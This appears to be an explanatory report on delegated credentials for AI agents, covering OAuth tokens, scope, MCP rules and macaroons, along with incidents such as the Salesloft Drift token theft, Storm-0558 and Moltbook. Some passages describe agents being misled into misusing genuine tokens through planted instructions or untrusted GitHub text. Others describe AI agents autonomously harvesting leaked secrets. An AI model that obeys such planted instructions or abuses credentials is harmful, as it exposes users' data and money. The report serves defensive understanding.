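# Delegated credentials and agent identity after credential theft

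## Credentials, tokens and the parties that issue and check them

A delegated credential is a piece of data that lets one party act for another, within limits, without knowing the other's password. Web services have relied on such credentials for well over a decade, for example to let a printing site fetch a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. AI agents now use them to read people's mail, edit their calendars and spend their money, and some agents pass some of that work to other agents. Delegation depends on each credential staying with the party that received it, but thieves do steal credentials, and most services cannot tell the thief from the agent the credential was stolen from.

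An AI agent, in this context, is software that uses a language model to choose actions as it runs and then carries them out on outside services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, gives a similar definition. This excludes a chatbot that only produces text, and also a script that books the same flight every Monday, because a programmer chose that action in advance. South also points out that agents receive instructions differently. A travel website collects its customer's wishes through a form, and a click on "pay" is a fairly clear record of consent. An agent may get its instructions from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice note, and the model has to work out what the user wants and how much the user has authorised.

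The discussion uses one example throughout. Ana asks a planning agent to book a trip. The planning agent checks which days she is free, chooses a trip, and hands the booking to another company's booking agent. The booking agent adds the trip to Ana's calendar through a calendar service and pays for it through a payment service.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication means establishing who someone is. Authorization means deciding what they may do. People often confuse the two, partly because a single login screen often does both jobs. Ana can prove that she is Ana and still have no right to read her manager's calendar. South notes that a service dealing with an agent must establish two identities, that of the software calling it and that of the user who delegated authority to that software.

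The usual framework for this kind of delegation is OAuth 2.0. Before it, a user who wanted one application to access her data in another generally had to share her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text. It gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all of them. A break-in at any one application exposed all the data the password protected.

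OAuth replaces the shared password with tokens and divides the work among four roles:

- The **principal** is the person, organisation or program whose authority a request claims to carry. Here it is Ana. OAuth's own term is "resource owner".
- The **client** is the application that makes the requests. The planning agent is a client, and so is the booking agent.
- The **authorization server** authenticates the principal, obtains her consent and issues tokens to the client.
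- The **resource server** holds the data or performs the action, and checks the token that the client presents. The calendar service and the payment service are resource servers.

A program that acts on its own account, such as a nightly backup job, is principal and client at once. A fifth term, identity provider, means the service that authenticates principals and vouches for them to others. The same company often runs the identity provider and the authorization server, sometimes as a single system, and in Ana's case one system does both jobs. (OAuth documents also speak of a "user-agent". That is the web browser, and has nothing to do with AI.)

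### From consent to the first call

OAuth offers several ways for a client to obtain a token. The authorization code grant, which Hardt describes step by step, matters most here. Suppose Ana is connecting the planning agent to her calendar for the first time.

1. The planning agent sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. The link contains the agent's public identifier, the permissions it wants, the web address to which the browser should return, and a random value that the agent will expect to see again.
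2. The authorization server authenticates Ana and asks whether she agrees to the request. She types her password here and nowhere else, so the agent never sees it.
3. Ana agrees. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a short string that the agent can use once. Hardt recommends that the code last ten minutes at most.
4. The planning agent sends the code straight to the authorization server, without going through the browser, and authenticates itself at the same time with a secret of its own.
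5. The authorization server confirms that it issued this code to this client and that the return address matches. It then replies with an access token, a lifetime (3,600 seconds in Hardt's sample) and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
6. The planning agent calls the calendar service, with the access token in a header of the request. The calendar service checks the token and returns Ana's free days.

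Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it. The code itself does pass through the browser, and a thief could use it during the few minutes before it expires. If someone presents a code a second time, the authorization server must refuse it and should, where possible, cancel any tokens already issued for that code. OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates the framework with later security advice, adds a further precaution called Proof Key for Code Exchange. The client generates a random secret, sends only a hash of it in step 1, and reveals the secret in step 4, so a thief who has only the code cannot redeem it.

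Step 4 also assumes that the client can keep a secret. An agent on its operator's own servers can do this, and OAuth classes it as a confidential client. When a program is installed on the user's laptop, anyone with the program can extract any secret it contains. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group that publishes on agent standards, gives the example of a desktop assistant and classes it as a public client in this setting. Ana's planning agent runs on a server, so it is a confidential client.

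### Kinds of token

An access token is a short-lived credential that lets its presenter use a resource server. A refresh token lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. The client sends it to the authorization server and never to a resource server, so fewer parties see it. The authorization server can end an agent's access by refusing the next refresh, without revoking every access token in circulation. Refresh tokens also let an agent keep working while its user is away. Tabata (2026) discusses them in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* as tools for agents that continue "long after the initial user interaction". The drawback is that a long-lived credential remains on the agent's server during that time.

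Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The holder does not have to prove anything else, such as possession of a cryptographic key. Jones and Hardt therefore advise a lifetime of an hour or less. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends the same limit.

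An identity token carries information about a user and how she logged in, while an access token carries permission to use something. The two are easy to confuse because they often come in the same format.

### How a resource server checks a token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs. A JWT is a string of text in three parts: a header, a set of named values known as claims, and a digital signature over both. The claims in the planning agent's token might look like this:

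```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "ana-5521",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com/",
  "client_id": "planning-agent",
  "scope": "events.read events.write",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "jti": "c04e91d7"
}
```

These are, in order, the issuer, the subject (the user for whom the authorization server issued the token), the audience (the service where the token is valid), the client, the scope (the operations the token permits), the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, and a serial number. This token is valid for one hour from 09:00 UTC on December 5, 2026.

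The authorization server makes the signature with a private key and publishes the matching public key. With the public key anyone can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the token since, but nobody can use it to sign a new token. The calendar service can therefore check a token by itself. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, prescribes the checks:

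- The header must mark the token as an access token, which stops an identity token from passing as one.
- The issuer must exactly match the authorization server that the calendar service expects.
- The audience must include the calendar service itself. A token for the payment service fails here, however genuine it is.
- The signature must verify under one of the issuer's published keys, and the service must reject any token whose header declares that it has no signature.
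- The expiry time must lie in the future, give or take a few minutes for clocks that disagree.

The subject is not on this list, because there is no single correct value for it to match. Once the token has passed, the calendar service reads the subject to decide whose calendar to open, and compares the scope with the operation that the agent has requested. (Bertocci's own sample token has a lifetime of about 245 days. That is harmless in an illustration and would be a terrible setting in practice.)

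These checks cover only the token, not whoever presented it. The `client_id` claim contains the planning agent's identifier, but a thief who copies the token copies that too. Unlike plain bearer tokens, sender-constrained tokens address this gap by requiring proof that the presenter holds a particular private key.

A resource server can also look up a token at the authorization server. The token may then be just a long random string, with all the information about it stored there. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies the query. The resource server sends the token and authenticates itself, so that outsiders cannot use the service to test guesses. If the token is valid, the authorization server replies `"active": true`, usually with the scope, client, subject and expiry time. Otherwise it replies `"active": false` and should give no reason, since the reason might help an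 attacker.

The two methods differ most when a token is cancelled before it expires. Suppose the authorization server cancels Ana's nine o'clock token at ten past nine. A calendar service that only checks signatures will go on accepting it until ten, because nothing in the token has changed. A service that looks up every token will refuse it on the next call. Each lookup requires a network round trip, however, and a service that reduces lookups by saving the answers for five minutes may accept the cancelled token for up to five minutes more. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a similar trade-off between "stateful" login systems, whose central records are easier to revoke, and "stateless" ones, whose self-contained tokens cope better with heavy traffic and with services that belong to different organisations. A resource server can also look up a signed JWT, so the token format does not dictate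 which method it uses.

### Tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface for agents to find and use tools and data sources, such as a calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that one agent uses to send a task to another and receive the result.

MCP adopts the OAuth roles nearly unchanged. The program that exposes a tool, the MCP server, is a resource server, and the agent's side of the connection is an OAuth client. According to South, the first version had no authentication at all, and the Model Context Protocol specification still makes authorization optional. Tools that run as local programs on the same machine should take their credentials from their environment instead, which in practice often means a settings file or a variable that other software on the machine can read. The July 2026 revision tightened several details, but Tabata judges that it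 introduced no fundamentally new ideas and that established OAuth practice applies to agents. That seems right for a single agent calling a single tool, but it is less clear for the connection between the tool and the service behind it. South observed in 2025 that MCP had no full standard for how an MCP server authenticates to the service it wraps, so developers built their own methods.

Companies can also make the consent decision for the user. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension that lets an organisation grant access to tools centrally, through its identity provider, so that employees find them connected at first login. If Ana were travelling for work, an administrator might have made the step 2 decision months earlier. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and messaging for agents among the priorities for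 coming releases.

### The credentials in Ana's trip

When the planning agent hands over the booking, it sends a task message and a token. In a step called token exchange, the booking agent trades that token at the authorization server for two new ones, one for each service it needs to call.

The task message is a request in ordinary language, not a credential. It might be a request to book the 9:40 to Lisbon and charge Ana's card, and the booking agent's model determines the agent's actions from it. None of the checks above apply to the message, so the token sent with it can be genuine, unexpired and correct in every claim even when the message contains a request for a flight that Ana never wanted.

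| Step | Credential | Who holds it | Who could steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana logs in | Password, then a session cookie | Ana and her browser | A phishing site; malware on her laptop |
| Her browser returns to the planning agent | Authorization code | The browser, briefly | Another program on the laptop that intercepts the redirect |
| The planning agent redeems the code | The agent's own client secret | The planning agent | An intruder on its server; anyone who can read its configuration |
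| The planning agent reads the calendar | Access token and refresh token | The planning agent; the calendar service sees the access token only | An intruder on the agent's server; a reader of careless logs |
| The planning agent hands over the booking | Token that accompanies the task | Both agents | An intruder at either company; a dishonest booking agent |
| The booking agent trades that token in | The booking agent's own client secret | The booking agent | An intruder on its server |
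| The booking agent adds the trip to the calendar | Access token for the calendar service | The booking agent and the calendar service | An intruder at either |
| The booking agent pays | Access token for the payment service | The booking agent and the payment service | An intruder at either |

The table omits the authorization server's private signing key because no agent or service in the chain ever holds it. A thief who obtained the key could create tokens in Ana's name or anyone else's, and those tokens would pass the calendar service's signature check.

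## Stolen credentials, forged credentials and what each lets an attacker do

The calendar service would accept a token that an attacker forged with a stolen signing key, a genuine token that an intruder copied from the planning agent's server, or a genuine token that the planning agent presented after an attacker had misled it. The service cannot distinguish between them. Because the causes differ, a defence that stops one attack may do nothing about another.

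### Theft, forgery and misuse

Suppose the authorization server issues a token to the planning agent at 09:00, and an intruder copies it at 09:20 and uses it from another computer. In this theft, every claim in the token is still true, but the party presenting it is not the agent it was issued to.

A forged token is one that the authorization server never issued. An attacker writes the claims, perhaps with Ana's identifier as the subject and whatever scope seems useful. The calendar service accepts the token because the attacker also has the signing key, or because the service validates tokens badly, for instance by accepting one without a signature. (A forged request is something else: a message sent in the name of a principal who did not make it.)

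In misuse, an attacker prompts the rightful holder of a token to present it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal or forge one. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a weakness of this sort in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which could expose an automated build system's secrets when it processed untrusted text on GitHub.

| Case | What is wrong | What the token passes | What could catch it |
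|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Who presents it | Every check on the token; also a lookup, until someone cancels the token | Proof that the presenter holds a private key; a list of permitted network addresses; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| Token forged with a stolen signing key | Where it came from | The signature check and every check on the claims | A lookup in the issuer's record of the tokens it issued; monitoring; withdrawal of the key |
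| Forged token accepted through faulty validation | Where it came from, and the resource server's software | The checks that the software does make | Correct validation |
| Genuine token, misled holder | Why the holder is using it | Everything, including proof of a private key | A check on the action itself |

A lookup at the authorization server is useful against forgery and nearly useless against a fresh theft. If the calendar service asks about the stolen nine o'clock token, the answer is that the token is active, and it stays that way until someone notices the theft. If the service asks about a forged token, an authorization server that keeps a record of what it has issued will find no entry. (One that merely verifies the signature again will make the same mistake as the calendar service.)

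Sender-constrained tokens stop a thief who has copied only the token, but not a forger who has the authorization server's signing key, because the forger can name their own key in the token and prove they hold it.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. These connections use OAuth tokens, and Drift held the tokens for all of its customers, so a single break-in at Drift could give a thief access to data at hundreds of other companies.

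The break-in started months before anyone noticed. The Record reported that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found that the thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded the contents of code repositories, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. The thief then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, and took the customers' tokens. When CyberScoop reported these findings, Salesloft had not explained how the thief got into the GitHub account or obtained the tokens.

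*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, describes how the thief used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce systems. The thief counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in them and exported large volumes of data, then searched that data for more credentials, including AWS access keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main aim. The thief also deleted the query jobs, but the logs were unaffected, so victims could still reconstruct what had happened.

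| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8 | First known use of the stolen tokens against Salesforce customers |
| August 9 | The thief uses tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| August 18 | Last use against Salesforce customers that Google's first report could confirm |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens for Drift; Salesforce removes Drift from its marketplace |
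| August 26 | Google publishes its report |
| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens, announces that it has revoked them, and disables the connection between Drift and Workspace |

The Salesforce tokens kept working for 12 days after the first known misuse, and the Drift Email tokens for up to 19. The full exposure windows were longer, since the thief must have taken the tokens before using them. Part of the delay for email came from underestimating the scope of the theft early on. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. By August 28, Google was advising customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

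Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. An API key is a fixed string that works much like a bearer token, often with no expiry date. According to The Hacker News, Salesloft said it was handling the OAuth connections itself but asked customers who managed their own API keys to revoke and replace them.

Revoking Drift's tokens also did not disable the credentials inside the stolen data. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched the data taken from its Salesforce system and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. According to The Record, the thief copied Cloudflare's data between August 12 and 17, and Cloudflare first heard from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23. The thief could have been trying the tokens for up to 11 days before Cloudflare had any reason to look for them.

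Estimates of the number of affected organisations vary widely. Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). The figure of 700 is best read as an upper estimate of exposure, because it counts organisations that the thief may have reached, many of which may have lost little or nothing.

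The thief had genuine tokens and did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software, so only the way the tokens were used could reveal the theft. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two customers of Darktrace, a company that monitors networks for anomalies. On August 17 Darktrace saw an account at one customer log in through Drift from an unfamiliar network address while its user was active somewhere else. The next day an account at the other customer logged in from the same address. Within one minute the thief had queried the records, started an export job and sent a request to delete a job. Darktrace's system suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person to confirm, which could not be expected to happen within a minute.

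### Storm-0558: forging tokens with a stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, describes an attack that used forged credentials. In May and June 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which the review links to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

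Two failures at Microsoft made this possible. Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, with separate signing keys, and a consumer key should not open an organisation's mail. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were.

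The stolen key alone would have let the group forge tokens only for consumer mailboxes. A second failure exposed organisations' mailboxes too. At customers' request, Microsoft had provided one common place to find the signing keys of both systems, but it did not adequately update the software libraries that check tokens, so they did not distinguish consumer keys from organisations' keys. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, accepted forged tokens for government mailboxes because the signatures verified, although under the wrong issuer's key. Together, the two failures gave Storm-0558 access to practically any Exchange Online account. The Drift thief, by contrast, could reach only customers that had connected Drift, and only the data that Drift could access.

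The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. State had paid for a premium licence that logged every access to mail items, and its security team had written a rule that raised an alert when an application accessed a mailbox in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could have been normal, but the team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on June 16. Few if any other victims had the same log, and even organisations that had it seldom analysed it closely.

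Microsoft then took ten days to establish that the tokens were forged rather than stolen. It assumed at first that someone had compromised a device or stolen credentials in the usual way. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the attackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices, and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Nothing on those devices could have explained the intrusion. Microsoft did not discover until June 26 that the tokens had never come from its identity system. The group had got into six more State Department accounts between June 21 and June 24.

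According to the review's chronology, Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, then cleared saved data in its other systems so that tokens made with the key would stop working. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost at once, which Microsoft took as a sign that the measure had worked. Because Microsoft's identity system no longer signed anything with the key, every token signed with it had to come from the attackers, so Microsoft could search its logs for those tokens to identify victims. A stolen token is harder to investigate because the thief and the rightful holder send requests with the same token.

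How the key left Microsoft was still unknown when the review appeared. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it publicly named a file saved during a system crash as the most probable route. It corrected this in March 2024 because it had found no such file containing the key. The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 by stealing an engineer's authentication token and replaying it to log in as that engineer. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected but has produced no specific evidence.

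### Moltbook: holding another agent's token

The Drift tokens belonged to an AI product, but the thief used them to reach ordinary business records. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, a token identified the agent itself. Each agent used an API key to post, comment, vote and exchange private messages. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls such a token "effectively, an agent's proof of identity" in *Lessons from Moltbook*.

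Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the cloud security company found Moltbook's entire database open to anyone. The website's code contained a database key, which is normal for the type of database Moltbook used, but Moltbook had not set the rules that limit what a visitor can do with that key. The database contained API tokens for 1.5 million agents but listed only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner.

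Anyone with a Moltbook agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Other agents and their owners could not detect the impersonation, because the site had no second credential to distinguish an agent from someone who had copied its token. The attacker also gained the agent's reputation, so the best-known agents were the most valuable to impersonate. *Agents run amok*, published by Okta, which sells identity services, gives the example of an attacker taking over a popular agent to promote fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. The site also had no way to verify whether an "agent" was a language model or a person with a script.

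Wiz also found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the open database. Some contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. As in the Drift case, victims would have to cancel those credentials elsewhere. The open database also let Wiz edit any post on the site, and Wiz changed one as a test. An attacker could have put instructions in a trusted agent's posts without using that agent's token. Any agent that followed those instructions would have been using its own genuine credentials.

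Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook closed access to the table of agents' tokens 83 minutes later. Closing everything took until 01:00 the next day, partly because the first fixes blocked reading but left the posts open to editing. Copied tokens still worked after the database was closed, so Moltbook also reset every agent's API key, according to the security company Aviatrix. Wiz does not report that anyone used the tokens to do harm, so the case shows only what an attacker could do with such a token.

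### Application secrets and AI-run attacks in late 2026

A thief can also steal the secret that an application uses to authenticate itself to the authorization server. This secret alone would not let the thief open Ana's calendar, because that would also require an authorization code or a refresh token. But many business applications act on their own behalf, and OAuth lets such an application obtain an access token with just its identifier and secret. No user logs in, so the thief has no password or second factor to get past. The thief can get a new, genuine token from the authorization server whenever the old one expires, so a short token lifetime gives little protection. The thief's access lasts until someone cancels the secret.

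Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) reports that attackers have automated this kind of theft. They use ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). ARTEX gives hacking tools to agents driven by language models. The agents search GitHub for OAuth application secrets that developers have left in public code. They then sign in as the application and act inside the organisation's part of Microsoft's cloud.

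Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that Microsoft's researchers saw the sign-ins start on October 28, all from one network address and with credentials that were still valid. In one case the attackers took data from storage accounts and Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. They also ran Azure's AI services at the victim's expense.

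The clearest timings come from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). It describes an agent that was taking data from a victim's Key Vault five minutes after it began searching GitHub. When its requests failed because they were in the wrong format for that version of the service, the agent read the errors and succeeded about 28 seconds later, without human help. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article and one of its employees wrote it, but these figures come from Microsoft. The article also cites an FBI alert about ARTEX, according to which some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

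The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports a larger operation that Google's threat researchers observed, in which a criminal group used a team of AI agents to collect thousands of credentials belonging to third parties in under six hours.

These figures show how little time remains once an attacker starts looking. Salesloft and Salesforce needed 12 days from the first known misuse, Microsoft needed eight days from State's report, and even Moltbook's 83 minutes would have been far too slow. None of the figures measures the time from a leak to its first abuse, which is what GitGuardian's article says has changed. The five minutes started when the agent began its search, and the secret may have been public for months by then.

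Most of this activity speeds up existing methods of attack. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including the state-linked Salt Typhoon, and describes them as speeding up what they already did, including attacks on credentials. One of the six, Storm-0940, used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service companies. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the attack led to the abuse of application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments. As with Drift, the attackers reached many customers through one supplier.

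### Session tokens and keys for AI services

After a user logs in, a website gives her browser a session token so that she does not have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the token and uses it in another browser skips the login, including any second factor such as a code sent to her phone. Malicious programs known as infostealers collect these tokens in bulk from infected computers, and criminals sell them.

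Okta examined one such collection, which someone had released for free on Telegram on August 2, 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of them unexpired. It also found 9,829 for Google, 9,213 of them unexpired, but Google uses the same token for all its services, so most of these may have had nothing to do with AI. The collection also contained 24 API keys for AI services that still worked.

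Okta counted tokens by their expiry dates and did not report trying to log in with them. Some would probably have failed because their owners had cancelled the sessions or the service accepted only known network addresses, so fewer tokens would be usable than unexpired, by an unknown amount. A thief who gets in can use the AI service at the owner's expense and read whatever the account gives access to. Okta mentions one organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through a single stolen API key.

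Attackers sometimes replayed stolen session tokens within minutes of capturing them in a campaign against Microsoft 365 that ran from mid-July to late September 2026. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises an investigation of the campaign by the security company Huntress. The attackers captured the tokens from users who had just completed a full login with a second factor. At least 497 of more than 200,000 sign-in attempts succeeded, compromising 97 accounts at 79 organisations.

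Once inside, the attackers registered at least 48 of their own devices as trusted. In several organisations they also replaced the users' second factors with ones they controlled, often within hours. Unlike a session token, the new devices and second factors would not expire, and resetting the user's password did not remove them.

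## Scope: limiting what a token can be used for

A stolen session token usually lets a thief do almost anything the user could do on that site. An access token normally permits less, because the authorization server sets limits when it issues the token. Those limits still apply if the token is stolen or if an attacker misleads the rightful agent.

### Scope, audience, lifetime and standing permissions

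A token's scope limits what its holder can do, its audience limits which services accept it, and its lifetime limits how long it works. The scope of the planning agent's nine o'clock token lets its holder read and change events but not, for example, share the calendar with a stranger. A token can be narrow in one respect and wide in the others. A token that permits only reading but works for a year at every service Ana uses would still be dangerous if stolen.

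Standing permissions are what a service lets an account do whether or not any token exists. Ana can read, edit, share and delete her own calendar, but she can't edit her manager's. A token that acts for her can't either, even if it has the `events.write` scope. A thief can do more with the same scope if an administrator granted it, because an administrator may be able to edit everyone's calendar. Applications can also have their own standing permissions. The ARTEX attackers who signed in with leaked application secrets used those permissions, and no user's permissions limited what they could do.

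### Every scope at every service

A client can ask for one token that works at several services. According to *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the client is then asking for every scope at every service, so the number of rights requested is the number of scopes times the number of services.

Suppose Ana's booking agent asks for a single token with four scopes (`events.read`, `events.write`, `payments.read` and `payments.create`) for both the calendar service and the payment service. The token would carry eight rights, one for each scope at each service. Four of them do nothing, such as the right to read events at the payment service. The other four work, but the job needs only two of them: adding an event and making a payment.

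| What the booking agent holds | Rights requested | Rights that work | What one stolen token gives a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, four scopes, both services | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 | Reading and changing events, reading past payments and making new ones |
| Two tokens, each with two scopes at one service | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | Everything at one of the services |
| Two tokens, each with one scope at one service | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Either changing events or making payments |

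Splitting the token also protects Ana from the services. With the single token, every time the agent adds an event, the calendar service receives a credential that lets its holder spend her money, and an intruder in that service could use it.

A token that covers several services grants each of its scopes at every service, which does more damage when the services use the same scope names. Suppose an agent reads Ana's payments and writes a monthly summary into her calendar, and both services call their scopes `read` and `write`. One token for both gives 2 × 2 = 4 rights, all of which work. One of them is `write` at the payment service, which lets the holder make payments, although the agent only needed to read them. Jones and colleagues advise clients to be careful about how many services they name in a request, and the authorization server can refuse a request that names too many.

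### Narrower requests

A resource indicator is a parameter in which the client gives the web address of the service where it wants to use the token. The authorization server can then restrict the token's audience to that address. MCP requires clients to send the parameter even when the authorization server doesn't support it. A server that ignores the parameter may issue a token with a wider audience, so the client can't guarantee the restriction by itself.

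Even with one scope at one service, `payments.create` permits a payment of any amount to anyone. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, let a client describe what it wants in more detail. For Ana's flight the description might be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "card_payment",
  "locations": ["https://payments.example.com/"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "max_amount": {"currency": "EUR", "value": "240.00"},
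  "payee": "Example Air"
}]
```

The authorization server can show Ana the amount and the payee before she agrees, and the payment service can check each payment against them. A thief with this token could still buy a €240 ticket from Example Air, but couldn't send the money anywhere else. This works only if the payment service has defined such a request type and enforces it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found the same gap there. By default, the frameworks controlled which tools an agent could call, but not the values in the call.

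Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that Rich Authorization Requests don't cover combinations of permitted operations, or what the agent has already done. Three payments of €240 would each be within Ana's limit. Limiting the number of times a token can be used prevents such repetition, but only for that token. The payment service records the token's serial number on first use and refuses the token afterwards. The service's machines all need to share that record, or a thief could use the token on two of them at once.

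A stolen single-use token is useless to the thief once the agent has paid with it. If the thief uses it first, the agent's own payment fails, which gives someone a reason to investigate. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline of four agents that uses single-use tokens, each tied to one task. Its tests include attackers who hold the signing secret. A single-use rule can't stop these attackers, because they can make new tokens whenever they like. The pipeline also has a separate policy check.

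None of this limits the total across several tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps. The other was enforcement at the moment an agent calls a tool.

### Why MCP servers may not forward tokens

Suppose the planning agent reaches Ana's calendar through an MCP server that a small company runs. The agent sends the server a token. In the easiest design, which developers call token passthrough, the server forwards that token to the calendar service.

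In the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated July 28, 2026, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token that isn't meant for it. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server rather than forward the one it received. *Authorization* (2026) adds that MCP servers must not "accept or transit any other tokens".

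The main reason is the token's audience. Forwarding works only if one token is valid at both the MCP server and the calendar service, or if the calendar service doesn't check the audience. Either way, someone who steals the token from the small company can use it directly at the calendar service, bypassing any controls the MCP server applies. A malicious MCP server could do the same with tokens its clients send it. The calendar service's records would also be misleading, because the token identifies the planning agent while the requests come from another company's machines.

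With separate tokens, a thief who copies the agent's token can use it only at the MCP server. That may still give the thief a lot of access, since the server will read Ana's calendar for anyone who presents the token. Separate tokens limit an intruder on the MCP server only in theory, because the server stores the tokens for the calendar service, much as Drift stored its customers' tokens.

The tianpan.co blog post *OAuth in MCP* (May 2026) complains that the specification bans passthrough but leaves developers to work out how an MCP server should act for a user at another service. It cites an open request to add token exchange for this purpose, and describes current company integrations as improvised. South made much the same complaint in 2025. The July text requires a separate token and lets the MCP server act as an OAuth client to get one, but it still does not set out a procedure for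 carrying Ana's authority across to the other service.

### Macaroons: narrowing without the issuer

Under ordinary OAuth, the planning agent can't narrow a token by itself, because only the authorization server can reduce the scope. Prakash's *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, counts this among OAuth's weaknesses. The planning agent could ask the server for a narrower token, but that takes another request, and the server has to support it. Many people don't take this step. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* describes users who copy a whole OAuth token into an agent's prompt, which gives the agent everything the token permits.

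Attenuation means deriving a new credential that permits less than the original. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let any holder do this offline. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a message. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the tag.

Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to the planning agent. The service has a secret root key *K*, and it computes the first tag from an identifier for this macaroon:

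T₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Each restriction then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "operation = pay")

T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "amount ≤ 240 EUR")

T₃ = HMAC(T₂, "payee = Example Air")

The payment service computes T₀ and T₁ and gives the planning agent the identifier, the first restriction and T₁. The planning agent itself adds the restrictions on amount and payee. It then sends the booking agent the identifier, all three restrictions in plain text, and T₃, but not the earlier tags.

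When the booking agent pays, the payment service looks up *K*, recomputes the tags in order and compares the last one with T₃. If they match, it checks that the payment satisfies every restriction.

The booking agent can add a restriction, such as "before 09:30", because T₃ is all it needs to compute T₄. To remove the payee restriction, it would have to present T₂, the HMAC key used to compute T₃. It can't recover that key from T₃ and the text of the restriction. Changing €240 to €2,400 fails too, because every later tag would change. Adding "amount ≤ 10,000 EUR" at the end has no effect, since the payment must satisfy both limits.

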